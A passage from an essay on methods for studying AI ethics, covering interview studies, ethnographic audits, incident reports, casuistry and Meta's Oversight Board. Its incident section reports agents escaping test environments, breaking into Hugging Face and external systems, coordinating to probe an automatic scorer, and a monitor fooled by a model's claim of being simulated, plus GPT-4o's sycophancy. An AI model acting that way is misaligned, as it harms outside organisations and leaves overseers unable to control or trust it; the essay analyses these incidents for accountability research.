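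Ethics staff had more success when they could present a change as preparation for regulation, an improvement in product quality, or a response to a crisis such as bad press. Problems that fitted none of these descriptions rarely got priority. The paper's title adapts the term "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release. Some companies were more demanding and required an ethics review before release, alongside privacy and security reviews. Their senior managers read the documents closely enough to suspect cherry-picked data.

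The interviews also revealed practical obstacles that outsiders would have trouble guessing. Some models had incomplete documentation, or nobody fully understood them because the original developers had left. Many academic methods for measuring fairness require data on users' race or gender, which companies often lack. One social media team therefore measured how much the service varied between individual users, expecting that reducing this variation would also reduce differences between groups. Other companies without this data could learn from that workaround if they knew how well it had worked.

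Several of the 26 people interviewed lost their jobs, some before the study and some after their interviews. One said a company had laid off a senior ethics employee and then informally asked the interviewee to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

Ahlawat and colleagues built on an earlier interview study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, in which Ali and colleagues called ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to push for change inside their organisations. Ali and colleagues also found that companies' principles and ethics structures often had little connection with what happened to their products. The agreement between the two studies is better evidence about lost authority than Frimpong's comparison of public documents. But Ahlawat and colleagues did not interview the product teams that overruled the ethics staff, and many of the staff admitted that they knew little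 about how those teams reached their decisions. One staff member was frustrated by the compromises but still thought that product managers should make the final decision.

### What public statements can show

Researchers with no contacts inside a company can study what it publishes. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* counted words in OpenAI's public writing from December 2015 to July 2025. Of 424 articles on the company's website, 16 used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those did so only once. The article with the most uses announced a new compliance officer, and the word appeared only in the officer's previous job title. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Ethics words were more common in the company's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180.

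This is good evidence about how OpenAI presents its work to different audiences. But even simple word counts need careful interpretation. "Policy" was frequent in 2017 and 2018 because in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI through rewards, it means the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The paper includes this caveat.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* is less careful when it concludes that OpenAI engages in significant ethics-washing, which means using talk of ethics to protect a reputation without changing what the company does. OpenAI is an odd example because it hardly uses the word "ethics". The interviews suggest an innocent reason for this, since a technology officer avoided the word on purpose and ethics staff got further by talking about quality and compliance. OpenAI's staff might be doing a lot of ethical work under other names, or very little. Word counts cannot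 show which, and the paper itself calls for research that compares companies' statements with their practices.

### Watching a team build a system

For *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, Wu (2024) combined interviews, which depend on what people remember and choose to tell, with direct observation. From October to December 2023, Wu studied the AI laboratory of a Swiss-Maltese non-governmental organisation that works with diplomats, through online meetings, interviews and two trips to the laboratory in Belgrade. The team was building a system to transcribe conference sessions, summarise them and answer questions about them through a chatbot.

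The team had to decide what counted as a summary before the system could summarise a session. A linguist taught them to see a session as a series of questions and answers, and a debater taught them to see each answer as an argument with supporting facts. The team told the system to extract both. Then a colleague who had reported on the same event for years said she only needed to know what was new, which gave the team another research goal. Wu, a paid intern there, also wrote instructions for summaries, based on having attended a handful of conferences. Someone testing the finished system could measure its accuracy against some standard, but would not learn that the definition of a good summary came from these few people.

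The laboratory's manager worried that the chatbot might retrieve a politician's remark without its context and present a personal view as a country's official position. The team gave users a button that showed the source passages. The manager called such errors a performance problem, but Wu saw them as an ethical problem because they could mislead users. Wu concluded that every design decision is both technical and ethical.

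Wu drew on this experience to propose the ethnographic audit trail. An ordinary audit trail is a log of the steps taken to develop a system, and programmers often keep one with software that records every change to the code. A social scientist or ethicist working in the laboratory would keep an ethnographic trail alongside it, recording in order what options the team considered, who argued for each, who had the power to decide, and what pressures affected the choice. For the care-programme software, the programmers' log might show when they set the target to total cost, while an ethnographic trail might show who suggested cost, whether anyone proposed counting illnesses, and why the team decided against it.

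The proposal responds to a weakness in ethics-based auditing, in which an auditor checks an organisation's conduct against a set of ethical principles. Wu's example is the drug company AstraZeneca, whose audit Mökander and Floridi described in *Operationalising AI governance through Ethics-based auditing* (2023). AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to check its organisation and some of its AI projects against its published principles. The auditor turned each principle into statements and looked for evidence in interviews and company documents. For fairness, one statement was that AstraZeneca tries to use robust and inclusive datasets, and another began, "We treat people and communities fairly and equitably".

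An auditor can at least inspect a dataset, but the statement about treating people fairly only repeats the principle. An auditor who tried to apply it would face the same choice between measures of fairness that arose in the COMPAS dispute. Wu also objects that an auditor who starts from a fixed list of values may overlook problems not on it, and that one who arrives after the work is finished may never hear about the options the team rejected.

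Nobody has yet shown that ethnographic audit trails work in practice. Wu collected the kind of material such a trail would contain but did not keep a full one, and leaves open how an observer should pick out the important decisions from hundreds of small ones. The claim that every decision is an ethical one makes this harder, because it gives no reason to record one and skip another. Access is also difficult. Wu got in partly by being able to write some code, and noticed that people with more programming skill were trusted with more of the technical material. But an observer who helps to build the system changes what there is to observe. Companies may also be harder to enter than a non-governmental organisation, which has no competitors of the kind that make a company nervous about visitors.

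### Ethicists on the factory floor

Ethicists who join a project become less detached from it, but they can find out whether their advice changes anything. *From the ground up* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) describes the pair's work as the ethics team on an EU-funded project to bring AI into manufacturing plants in three countries. One worked on it full time and the other part time. They set general principles aside at the start and asked, for each proposed use of AI, what the worker currently did, with what tools, in how much time and under whose orders. They then made specific recommendations and revised them as the plans changed.

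One plan was for a camera and an AI system to watch a ribbon of material on its way to a mixer and warn the operator about twists. Anderson and Fort asked how long the operator had to make an adjustment, and learned that it was about 20 seconds, while moving between four feeding stations. They advised against adding warnings to the operator's work unless the plant slowed the feed, and the partners dropped the plan. On a later visit, Anderson and Fort saw that the operator was constantly moving and also had to handle a forklift and a control panel. Testing could not have revealed this problem, because there was no finished system to test.

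In another case, the partners wanted to use a virtual reality headset to read labels. Anderson and Fort read the safety brochure and found that the headset was not certified for places with a risk of explosion. The project later switched to a certified one. A plant's safety officer should have caught the problem too, so this case is a weak argument for hiring ethicists.

At the plants Anderson and Fort studied, process engineers sometimes told operators which settings to change but never touched the controls themselves, and it was unclear who would answer for a bad adjustment. AI suggestions would have added to the confusion. Anderson and Fort recommended that the plants settle who was responsible, and record the engineers' interventions, before any AI system began to suggest or make adjustments. They drew a general rule for industrial AI that any unclear responsibility for a task should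 be identified and clarified before AI is introduced. They treat this rule as part of what the broad principle of accountability requires. This is close to what Mittelstadt meant by using cases to specify principles, and a manager could act on the rule.

The researchers also heard things that companies would be unlikely to report. Some engineers admitted that they partly hoped AI would fail at a problem they had tried to solve a dozen times, because they would feel a bit stupid if it succeeded. In another case, a technology company promised that its AI would explain its advice on controlling a chemical reaction, and expected the operators to help train it. But neither the operators nor the managers knew why the reaction sometimes went wrong. Anderson and Fort suggested treating the work as an experiment and going through the reaction one stage at a time, so that the operators could learn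 too.

All this comes from the ethicists' own account of their success. The EU required the companies to accept an ethical review, and some showed little interest in it. The companies also limited how much the ethicists could talk to workers, which is a serious gap in a method based on the worker's situation.

### Hidden companies

How researchers gained access affected what they could report. Ahlawat and colleagues found their interviewees through LinkedIn, personal contacts and recommendations, not through employers, which probably helped people to speak bluntly. But the researchers had to rely on what those people told them. Anderson and Fort attended technical meetings and visited plants, but a committee with members from every partner vetted their articles before submission, and the two researchers could not name the companies or say what the plants made.

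Most of these studies keep the companies anonymous. This protects the people who talk to researchers, but readers cannot tell whether the eight companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study include any of the leading AI developers. Safety evaluators worked inside some AI companies in 2026, but they were studying different questions.

Anonymity also prevents readers of these studies from finding out what a team's decisions led to, such as whether the social media team's measure reduced differences between groups or whether the diagnostic tool ever reached patients. A case is much more useful to later developers if they can see what a team decided and what happened as a result, as they largely can with Amsterdam's welfare model.

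## Can reports on AI incidents serve as case studies?

When an AI system fails badly enough, its maker sometimes publishes what the team decided and what happened next, information that anonymous interview studies lack. Researchers who plan a case study choose a system and may find that it works well, whereas an incident report starts from a known failure. The company responsible usually writes the incident report. It can draw on training records, internal tests and its own staff, which few outside researchers can do, but it also decides what to leave out.

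### Databases built from public accounts

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It relies mostly on news reports and groups reports of the same event together, so a developer can look up how similar systems have failed. But a case can enter the catalogue only after somebody has noticed the harm, connected it with an AI system and made it public. A patient whom the care-programme software passed over, for example, would not have known that a score was the reason.

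The problem is worse for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that incident reporting relies largely on public information and so misses an agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The paper recommends that developers keep these records and give them to investigators on request.

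Automatic summaries add errors of their own. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in another incident collection, has a summary that an AI system wrote from press coverage. According to the summary, agents gained unauthorised access to outside companies, but "no agents left OpenAI's network". The summary does not explain how both can be true.

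### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later and published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that post "relatively thin". He was much happier with OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

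OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding them for good answers. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs-up was a proxy target, like medical costs in the care-programme software. It stood in for helpfulness, but people also approve of answers that agree with them.

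The account is more unusual in describing how OpenAI decided to launch the update. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery. Some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and the company had to decide whether their impressions justified holding back an update that had passed everything else. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch even when user trials looked good.

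Another company could act on this by testing for flattery before each release and deciding in advance what to do when testers' doubts conflict with good figures. Users had seen the flattery, but outsiders could not check OpenAI's explanation for it because only OpenAI had the reward settings, the test results and the testers' comments. The company called its view of the cause an "early assessment" and did not report testing whether the flattery went away without the thumbs-up reward.

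### OpenAI's agents in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI realised its own models were responsible at least a week after the first signs of trouble. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

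OpenAI did not disclose another incident until outsiders had done so. Since mid-May, its agents had been writing to a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts there and rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Fortune (2026) reported that within days, outside researchers had traced the agents to a dozen more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

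OpenAI then promised a framework for deciding which incidents to publish. It released six reports on 16 September and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

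Outsiders could check some of this because the agents had left traces on other people's systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in its own analysis. Like the hospital records in the care-programme study, such evidence is available without the company's permission. But outsiders cannot tell from a wiki's edit history why an agent was there.

The Hugging Face case has the fullest account on that question. OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder, that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test. It then invited in two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.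 About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

A flaw in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible. The agents soon worked out how to generate correct answers without solving the tasks, but in their reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check their methods. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. The revised explanation changes the lesson for other developers. Guarding the answers more closely would have done little good, but removing the impossible tasks might have prevented the attack.

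### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In each case the model had to find information hidden in a simulated network and was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

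Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on 30 July, six days after the company identified the incidents. Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than the models, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

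By September, Anthropic had revised both judgements. Its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that real systems then installed. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to interpret it as real. Anthropic now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The newest model's restraint was also partly luck. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

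*If we had a misalignment warning shot* observes that when researchers have looked closely at alarming AI behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. In this case, a closer look led to a less benign explanation. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but anyone who had treated the July report as a finished case study would have learned the wrong lesson from it.

Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed it, and staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in the models' training.

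Anthropic tested whether a monitor, an AI system that reads agents' records for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it, too, accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. This result should be useful to other companies, since any developer with a similar monitor can run the same comparison.

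Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can judge the company's interpretation of it for themselves. In July the company said it could not yet release other transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations. The search for a cause in training also used data that only Anthropic has.

Together, the two companies' incidents suggest that testing a capable agent on a task it cannot finish as intended is dangerous, at least when the barriers around it are weak. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and several of Anthropic's runs went wrong after the model could not reach its simulated target. Anthropic has since added a task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

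### Investigation by invitation

METR proposed in July 2026 that independent researchers should lead or review the investigation of serious incidents. Investigators would first establish what the agents did and whether the agents might have done worse in other circumstances, then look for the cause in training. METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data.

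The investigators had partial access at OpenAI, where they spent six days and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. When they noted that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and the scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

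METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they admitted that this affected judgement calls in the drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions, but relying on companies for future access puts investigators in an awkward position.

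The investigators asked about the agents' actions and reasoning, but they largely left out the development setting, which also matters for AI ethics. This includes how OpenAI came to run the test this way and why it took so long to notice. Fortune (2026) describes a related argument in which critics complained that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility by speaking of the agents' message boards as the work of several AI "civilizations". The flattery report is more informative about the company's own decisions, although nobody independent checked it.

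Future investigators may have less evidence. Both METR and Anthropic relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, but OpenAI found in tests that the written reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September 2026, is broader than OpenAI's. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR needed. On 5 December 2026, METR's front page listed no report on the incidents. It listed *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addresses a different question. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative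 from that report.

Some critics want investigators who can examine an incident without the company's invitation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation as OpenAI had limited this one. Common Dreams quotes a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for an American federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and can issue subpoenas. The new body could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and could bring in experts such as METR. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI systems behave, called more broadly in TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* for AI to meet the standards applied to other high-risk scientific research.

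An accident board for AI with the power to demand evidence would avoid the worst weakness of the OpenAI investigation, in which the company under investigation set the limits of the inquiry. The board would also need companies to look for incidents and report them, because AI failures can be harder to notice than an airliner crash. OpenAI's agents had been using the German wiki for more than three months before the public heard about it.

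### What failures leave out

Even well-investigated incidents are a skewed sample of what AI systems do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Ranking companies by known incidents would penalize those that search hardest for them. Leaving out incidents because they resemble earlier ones, as OpenAI did with the wiki, skews the sample further by hiding how often such incidents happen.

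Calculating an incident rate also requires counting the occasions when nothing went wrong, and the rate depends heavily on which occasions are included. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In a later simulation, where the only solution lay outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. None of these figures is the rate in ordinary use, because the first covers many runs in which the problem may never have arisen, and the others come from a simulation in which an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

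Incidents are also a poor guide to good practice, partly because a team that prevents a failure usually has no incident to report. The flattery case suggests that OpenAI should have listened to its testers, but outsiders do not know how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, or how often the company has held back an update because of such doubts.

One reply is that many professions learned mainly from failures. Medical ethics owes much to Nuremberg and Tuskegee, and aviation safety owes much to crash investigations. Nobody needed to know how common abusive experiments were before requiring doctors to get consent. A single bad case can show that a danger is real and how it arises, which is enough to justify a precaution when the harm is severe and the precaution is easy. Checking that a supposedly sealed test has no internet connection is one such precaution.

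The reply is weaker when a precaution has serious drawbacks. A company deciding how many false alarms to tolerate from a monitor, or how much weight to give users' approval, needs to know what happens during normal operation as well as when something goes wrong. Aviation collects that information too, through reports of near misses and data from routine flights. Amsterdam's welfare files come closer to providing it than any of these incident reports, because they include the results of a live trial.

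## How does a judgement about one case guide the next?

A developer who reads about an AI failure is usually building a different system. To learn from the failure, the developer has to decide which features of the old case mattered, whether the new system shares them, and what to do if it shares only some. Mittelstadt wanted case studies to define precedents but did not explain how to carry a judgement from one system to another. Philosophers and lawyers have older methods for doing this.

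### Casuistry

Casuistry compares a hard case with clear cases that people agree on. Catholic priests used it to advise people whose problems scripture did not cover. Gábriš (2019), in *Systematic versus Casuistic Approach to Law*, dates its high period from Martin Azpilcueta's handbook for confessors to Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters*. Casuistry later fell out of favour, and critics said casuists could excuse even murder with subtle arguments.

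Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived the method for modern ethics in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They thought moral understanding starts with typical examples of, say, cruelty or truth-telling, which even a small child can recognise. Jonsen later divided the method into three steps, which he called morphology, taxonomy and kinetics.

*Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) illustrates the steps with a wartime story taken from two other philosophers. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and near death. The mother reluctantly decided to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder her family if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one in trouble. The family could find no difference that mattered between the two young men and felt bound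 to rescue Jan.

Morphology means setting out the circumstances of a case and the maxims, or everyday moral rules, that apply to it. Here "help those who are in danger" conflicted with "protect your family". Taxonomy means placing the case in a series that runs from clear cases to hard ones. The family was sure that nobody should surrender Marius, so his imagined case was the clear one and Jan's was the hard one next to it. Kinetics concerns how one case changes people's judgement of others, as thinking about Marius changed the family's mind about Jan. An unusual case can also become a new clear case that people use to judge later ones.

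Removing a contradiction between two judgements does not tell people what to do in a third case. Paulo argues that they also need to state the rule they have reached, because they carry that rule forward to later cases. He adds that counting similarities does not help. Two cases can share many features but none that matters morally.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Toulmin's confidence in cases came partly from what he saw in the mid-1970s, when he worked with the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Congress had asked the commission for recommendations on medical and psychological experiments. Five of its eleven members were scientists, the others included lawyers and theologians, and many onlookers expected them to argue endlessly.

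In *Equity and Principles*, Toulmin (1982) reports that the members came close to agreement on almost everything, including how to obtain consent for research on five-year-olds, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. But when they explained their reasons, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. In Toulmin's words, "they could not agree why they agreed about it". In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement.

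Toulmin was there, but he also had a theory to promote, and his account is incomplete. The same commission wrote the Belmont Report, which sets out three general principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, notes that Congress had told the commission to look for such principles. So its members could agree on principles as well as cases, provided the principles were abstract enough, even though they disagreed about the deeper reasons. Still, the advice about consent gave a researcher who wanted to study young children much more practical guidance than the word "justice" did.

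### Precedents in law and medicine

Courts have the most developed system for using one judgement to guide the next. Paulo divides a typical decision in English-style common law into the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question and the result for the parties. Later courts use the ruling, but they need the facts to know when it applies. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, gives the example of an American defamation case in which the court set a rule for people who are not public figures. The court also described the plaintiff's position and explained which details mattered, so later courts could compare their plaintiffs with him. A court that finds an important difference can decline to follow the earlier ruling, which lawyers call distinguishing the case. Anonymous studies of AI companies often give later developers too few facts to make such comparisons.

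Legal precedents are also binding, so a judge sometimes has to follow a decision they think is wrong. But a precedent in ethics is only a reason, and better reasons can outweigh it.

People can sometimes judge cases without stating any rules. Toulmin describes how priests called pontiffs settled disputes in early Rome without having to give reasons. This worked because Rome was small, its people had similar ideas of fairness, and they trusted the pontiffs. Rules appeared when there were too many disputes for the pontiffs to handle and the city brought in junior judges whom people trusted less. Law schools also needed rules to teach, and the growing empire needed them to reconcile Roman law with foreign customs. AI development involves many companies in many countries, and their staff have no shared tradition. That makes it much more like the empire than the early city, so its precedents will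 need written rules.

Beauchamp and Childress reach a similar position starting from principles, which they expect people to specify step by step as problems arise. Beauchamp gives the example of a doctor who also does research and so has duties to both present and future patients. A first rule might forbid doctors to use their own patients as research subjects. If everyone would be better off with some doctors in both roles, a revised rule might allow it when the doctor tells patients about the conflict of interest.

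To justify such a rule, Beauchamp and Childress look for coherence. They begin with judgements people are very confident in, then adjust principles and judgements until they support one another. If a principle leads to an unacceptable verdict, they may revise the principle, or revise the verdict if the principle has strong support elsewhere. A careful casuist does much the same in practice. The main difference is that casuists treat principles as summaries of past judgements, while Beauchamp gives principles some authority of their own.

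### A worked example: from medical costs to user approval

The following comparison illustrates the method, but no court or ethics committee has ruled on it. The clear case is the care-programme software, which used medical costs as a measure of patients' need for care. Few people would defend the result, and the researchers confirmed its cause. The harder case is a chatbot trained on users' approval as a measure of helpfulness, as OpenAI partly did with its GPT-4o update. Should developers judge the two in the same way?

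| | Care-programme software | Chatbot trained on approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Likenesses** | | |
| What the developers wanted | To find patients who need care | To give helpful answers |
| Why the stand-in looked sensible | Sicker patients usually cost more | Helpful answers usually please people |
| Where the stand-in fails | Patients who get less care than they need | Answers that please without helping |
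| What a test against the stand-in shows | Good results | Good results |
| **Differences** | | |
| What the system does with the stand-in | Predicts it | Learns to get more of it |
| Better measures | Number of chronic conditions | Only partial ones, such as tests for flattery |
| Who is harmed | Mainly one group of patients | Potentially any user |
| Link between stand-in and goal | Cost is no part of being ill | Users often know whether an answer helped |

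The two cases share everything that made the first go wrong, so the lesson should carry over in some form, though their differences affect how it applies. Users are often good judges of an answer, so their approval deserves more weight than cost did, and banning its use would go too far. Comparing racial groups exposed the fault in the care-programme software, but the same comparison could miss flattery that affects everyone.

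The most important difference is that training a chatbot on approval changes its answers, in whatever direction wins more approval, whereas the care-programme software could not change a patient's costs to make its predictions look better. This makes the chatbot more worrying, because if flattery wins approval, further training can produce more of it.

A first rule drawn from the hospital case might be to train a system on the real goal and avoid stand-ins. Hospitals could come close to following it by counting illnesses. A chatbot developer could not, since nobody has a direct measure of helpfulness. A revised rule fits both cases:

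*Developers who train a system on a stand-in should write down where it is likely to differ from their real goal. Before release, they should test the system there, using a measure on which they did not train it. If training rewards the system for getting more of the stand-in, they should repeat the test after every change to the training and delay the release if the result is bad.*

OpenAI would have broken this rule, because it had no pre-release test specifically for flattery. The chatbot case also changes how the rule applies to hospitals. If a health system starts selecting patients by their number of chronic conditions, and clinics learn that extra diagnoses help their patients get places, the clinics have a reason to record more. The health system should therefore repeat its tests too.

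The music app at the far end of the series learns from which songs people finish. The app exists mostly to please the listener, so this stand-in can't differ much from the goal, and the rule requires little. Someone worried about teenagers who stay up all night listening might disagree, but the disagreement would at least be about a definite question, whether the app's goal includes the listener's sleep.

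### A repository of chatbot requests

For *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington designed a way to collect precedents for chatbots. In their project, a case is a request that a user might make, together with a judgement about which kinds of answer are appropriate. They used legal advice as their example and described four steps:

1. They collected real questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users, which sold their data, asked what its legal strategy should be.
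2. They held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, including two law students. The experts considered five kinds of reply, from a refusal to a detailed answer with specific facts, and explained what would affect their choice. For the game company, it mattered whether children played and whether advertisers also collected data.
3. They had a language model write new versions of each question that differed in one of these respects. In three versions of the game question, the advertisers collected no data, collected it separately, or collected it and shared it with the company.
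4. Members of the public would then judge which replies were appropriate and improve unclear cases. This step was still a proposal in 2023.

The third step is good casuistry because changing one detail at a time shows which details affect people's judgement. But the repository records what people consider a suitable answer, and nobody finds out what happened to the person who asked. It also doesn't cover how a company built its chatbot. These cases are therefore much less detailed than the ones Mittelstadt wanted.

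*Introduction*, by Andes, Wilkens and colleagues (2024), presents a journal issue of AI ethics cases meant for teaching. Several are invented, including one about a confidential AI adviser called iSoph. Invented cases are useful for practising moral judgement, but they cannot be evidence of what production systems do.

Case-based methods compete largely with Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from another model's feedback, guided by written principles. Caputo describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a detailed list of principles with roughly one instruction, to do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmful content than one trained on human feedback. This result challenges the view that vague principles achieve nothing without cases. However, the researchers had finer control with more specific principles, and they warned that the single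 instruction left the AI to decide what "good for humanity" meant.

Caputo suggests training models on principles together with human decisions about varied cases. This would make it easier to predict how a model will apply a principle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions a different approach, in which a system reuses a model's earlier decisions as precedents. That should make the system more consistent, but if nobody reviews the earlier decisions, it will also repeat any mistakes in them.

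### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has funded a more court-like institution, the Oversight Board. The Board reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and more of the difficult posts now involve AI. Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), members should treat past decisions as "highly persuasive" when the facts or policies are substantially similar. The Board publishes its decisions and reasons in a database. It accepts only some of the requests it receives, and the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) list "precedential impact" as one possible criterion for selecting them.

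Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. If identical posts remain in a similar context, the charter only requires Meta to analyse whether it is feasible to apply the ruling to them. The Board's precedents therefore influence its own later decisions more than they constrain Meta.

A Facebook user posted a realistic video, apparently made with AI, in which a Scottish councillor seemed to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another person reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed their reports before the Oversight Board took up the case. Meta then decided that the video broke no rules and needed no AI label. The Board's September 2026 ruling, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech because it accused refugees as a whole of serious crimes.

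The Board also asked what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech, using the casuist's technique of changing one feature of a case and judging it again. Most members would have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred a milder label, and another would have removed the video. A further minority did not accept that the video was hate speech. Agreement on cases is easier to reach than agreement on theories, but these members disagreed while applying the same written policies to the same video. A committee therefore cannot count on agreement, and Toulmin's commission may have been unusually harmonious.

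*Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board also strongly criticised the company's policies. It recommended wider use of labels and heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content. Meta must respond to such recommendations but does not have to adopt them (Quartz, 2026). By its own count, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*), but that figure alone does not show how many led to changes.

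### Choosing the likenesses that matter

Beauchamp's main objection to casuistry is that facts alone never settle a moral question. Suppose one person will die without another's bone marrow. To conclude that the second person ought to donate, we must add a value, such as a duty to help others survive in this way. Deciding which similarities between cases matter also requires values. The table above already reflects a view of what matters, because it compares how the two systems use their stand-ins and leaves out the programming languages their developers used. Caputo raises the same problem for case repositories. Following Sunstein, he points out that any two cases are alike and different in endless ways, and Feng and colleagues rely on a few experts to pick the ways that count.

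Casuists can reply that people discover which features matter by testing them. Paulo discusses Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a suit to save a drowning child should also give money to feed a starving one. A critic might object that many other people could feed the starving child. Singer answered by adding idle bystanders to the drowning case and asking whether their presence removes the duty to help, a question readers can answer without a theory of duty.

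This explains how people find the relevant features, but their answers still express values. Sunstein, who had defended reasoning by analogy, later accepted that it needs principles. The objection therefore succeeds against replacing principles with cases, but it barely weakens Mittelstadt's proposal, because he wanted cases to complement principles and make them more specific.

### Copying the industry's habits

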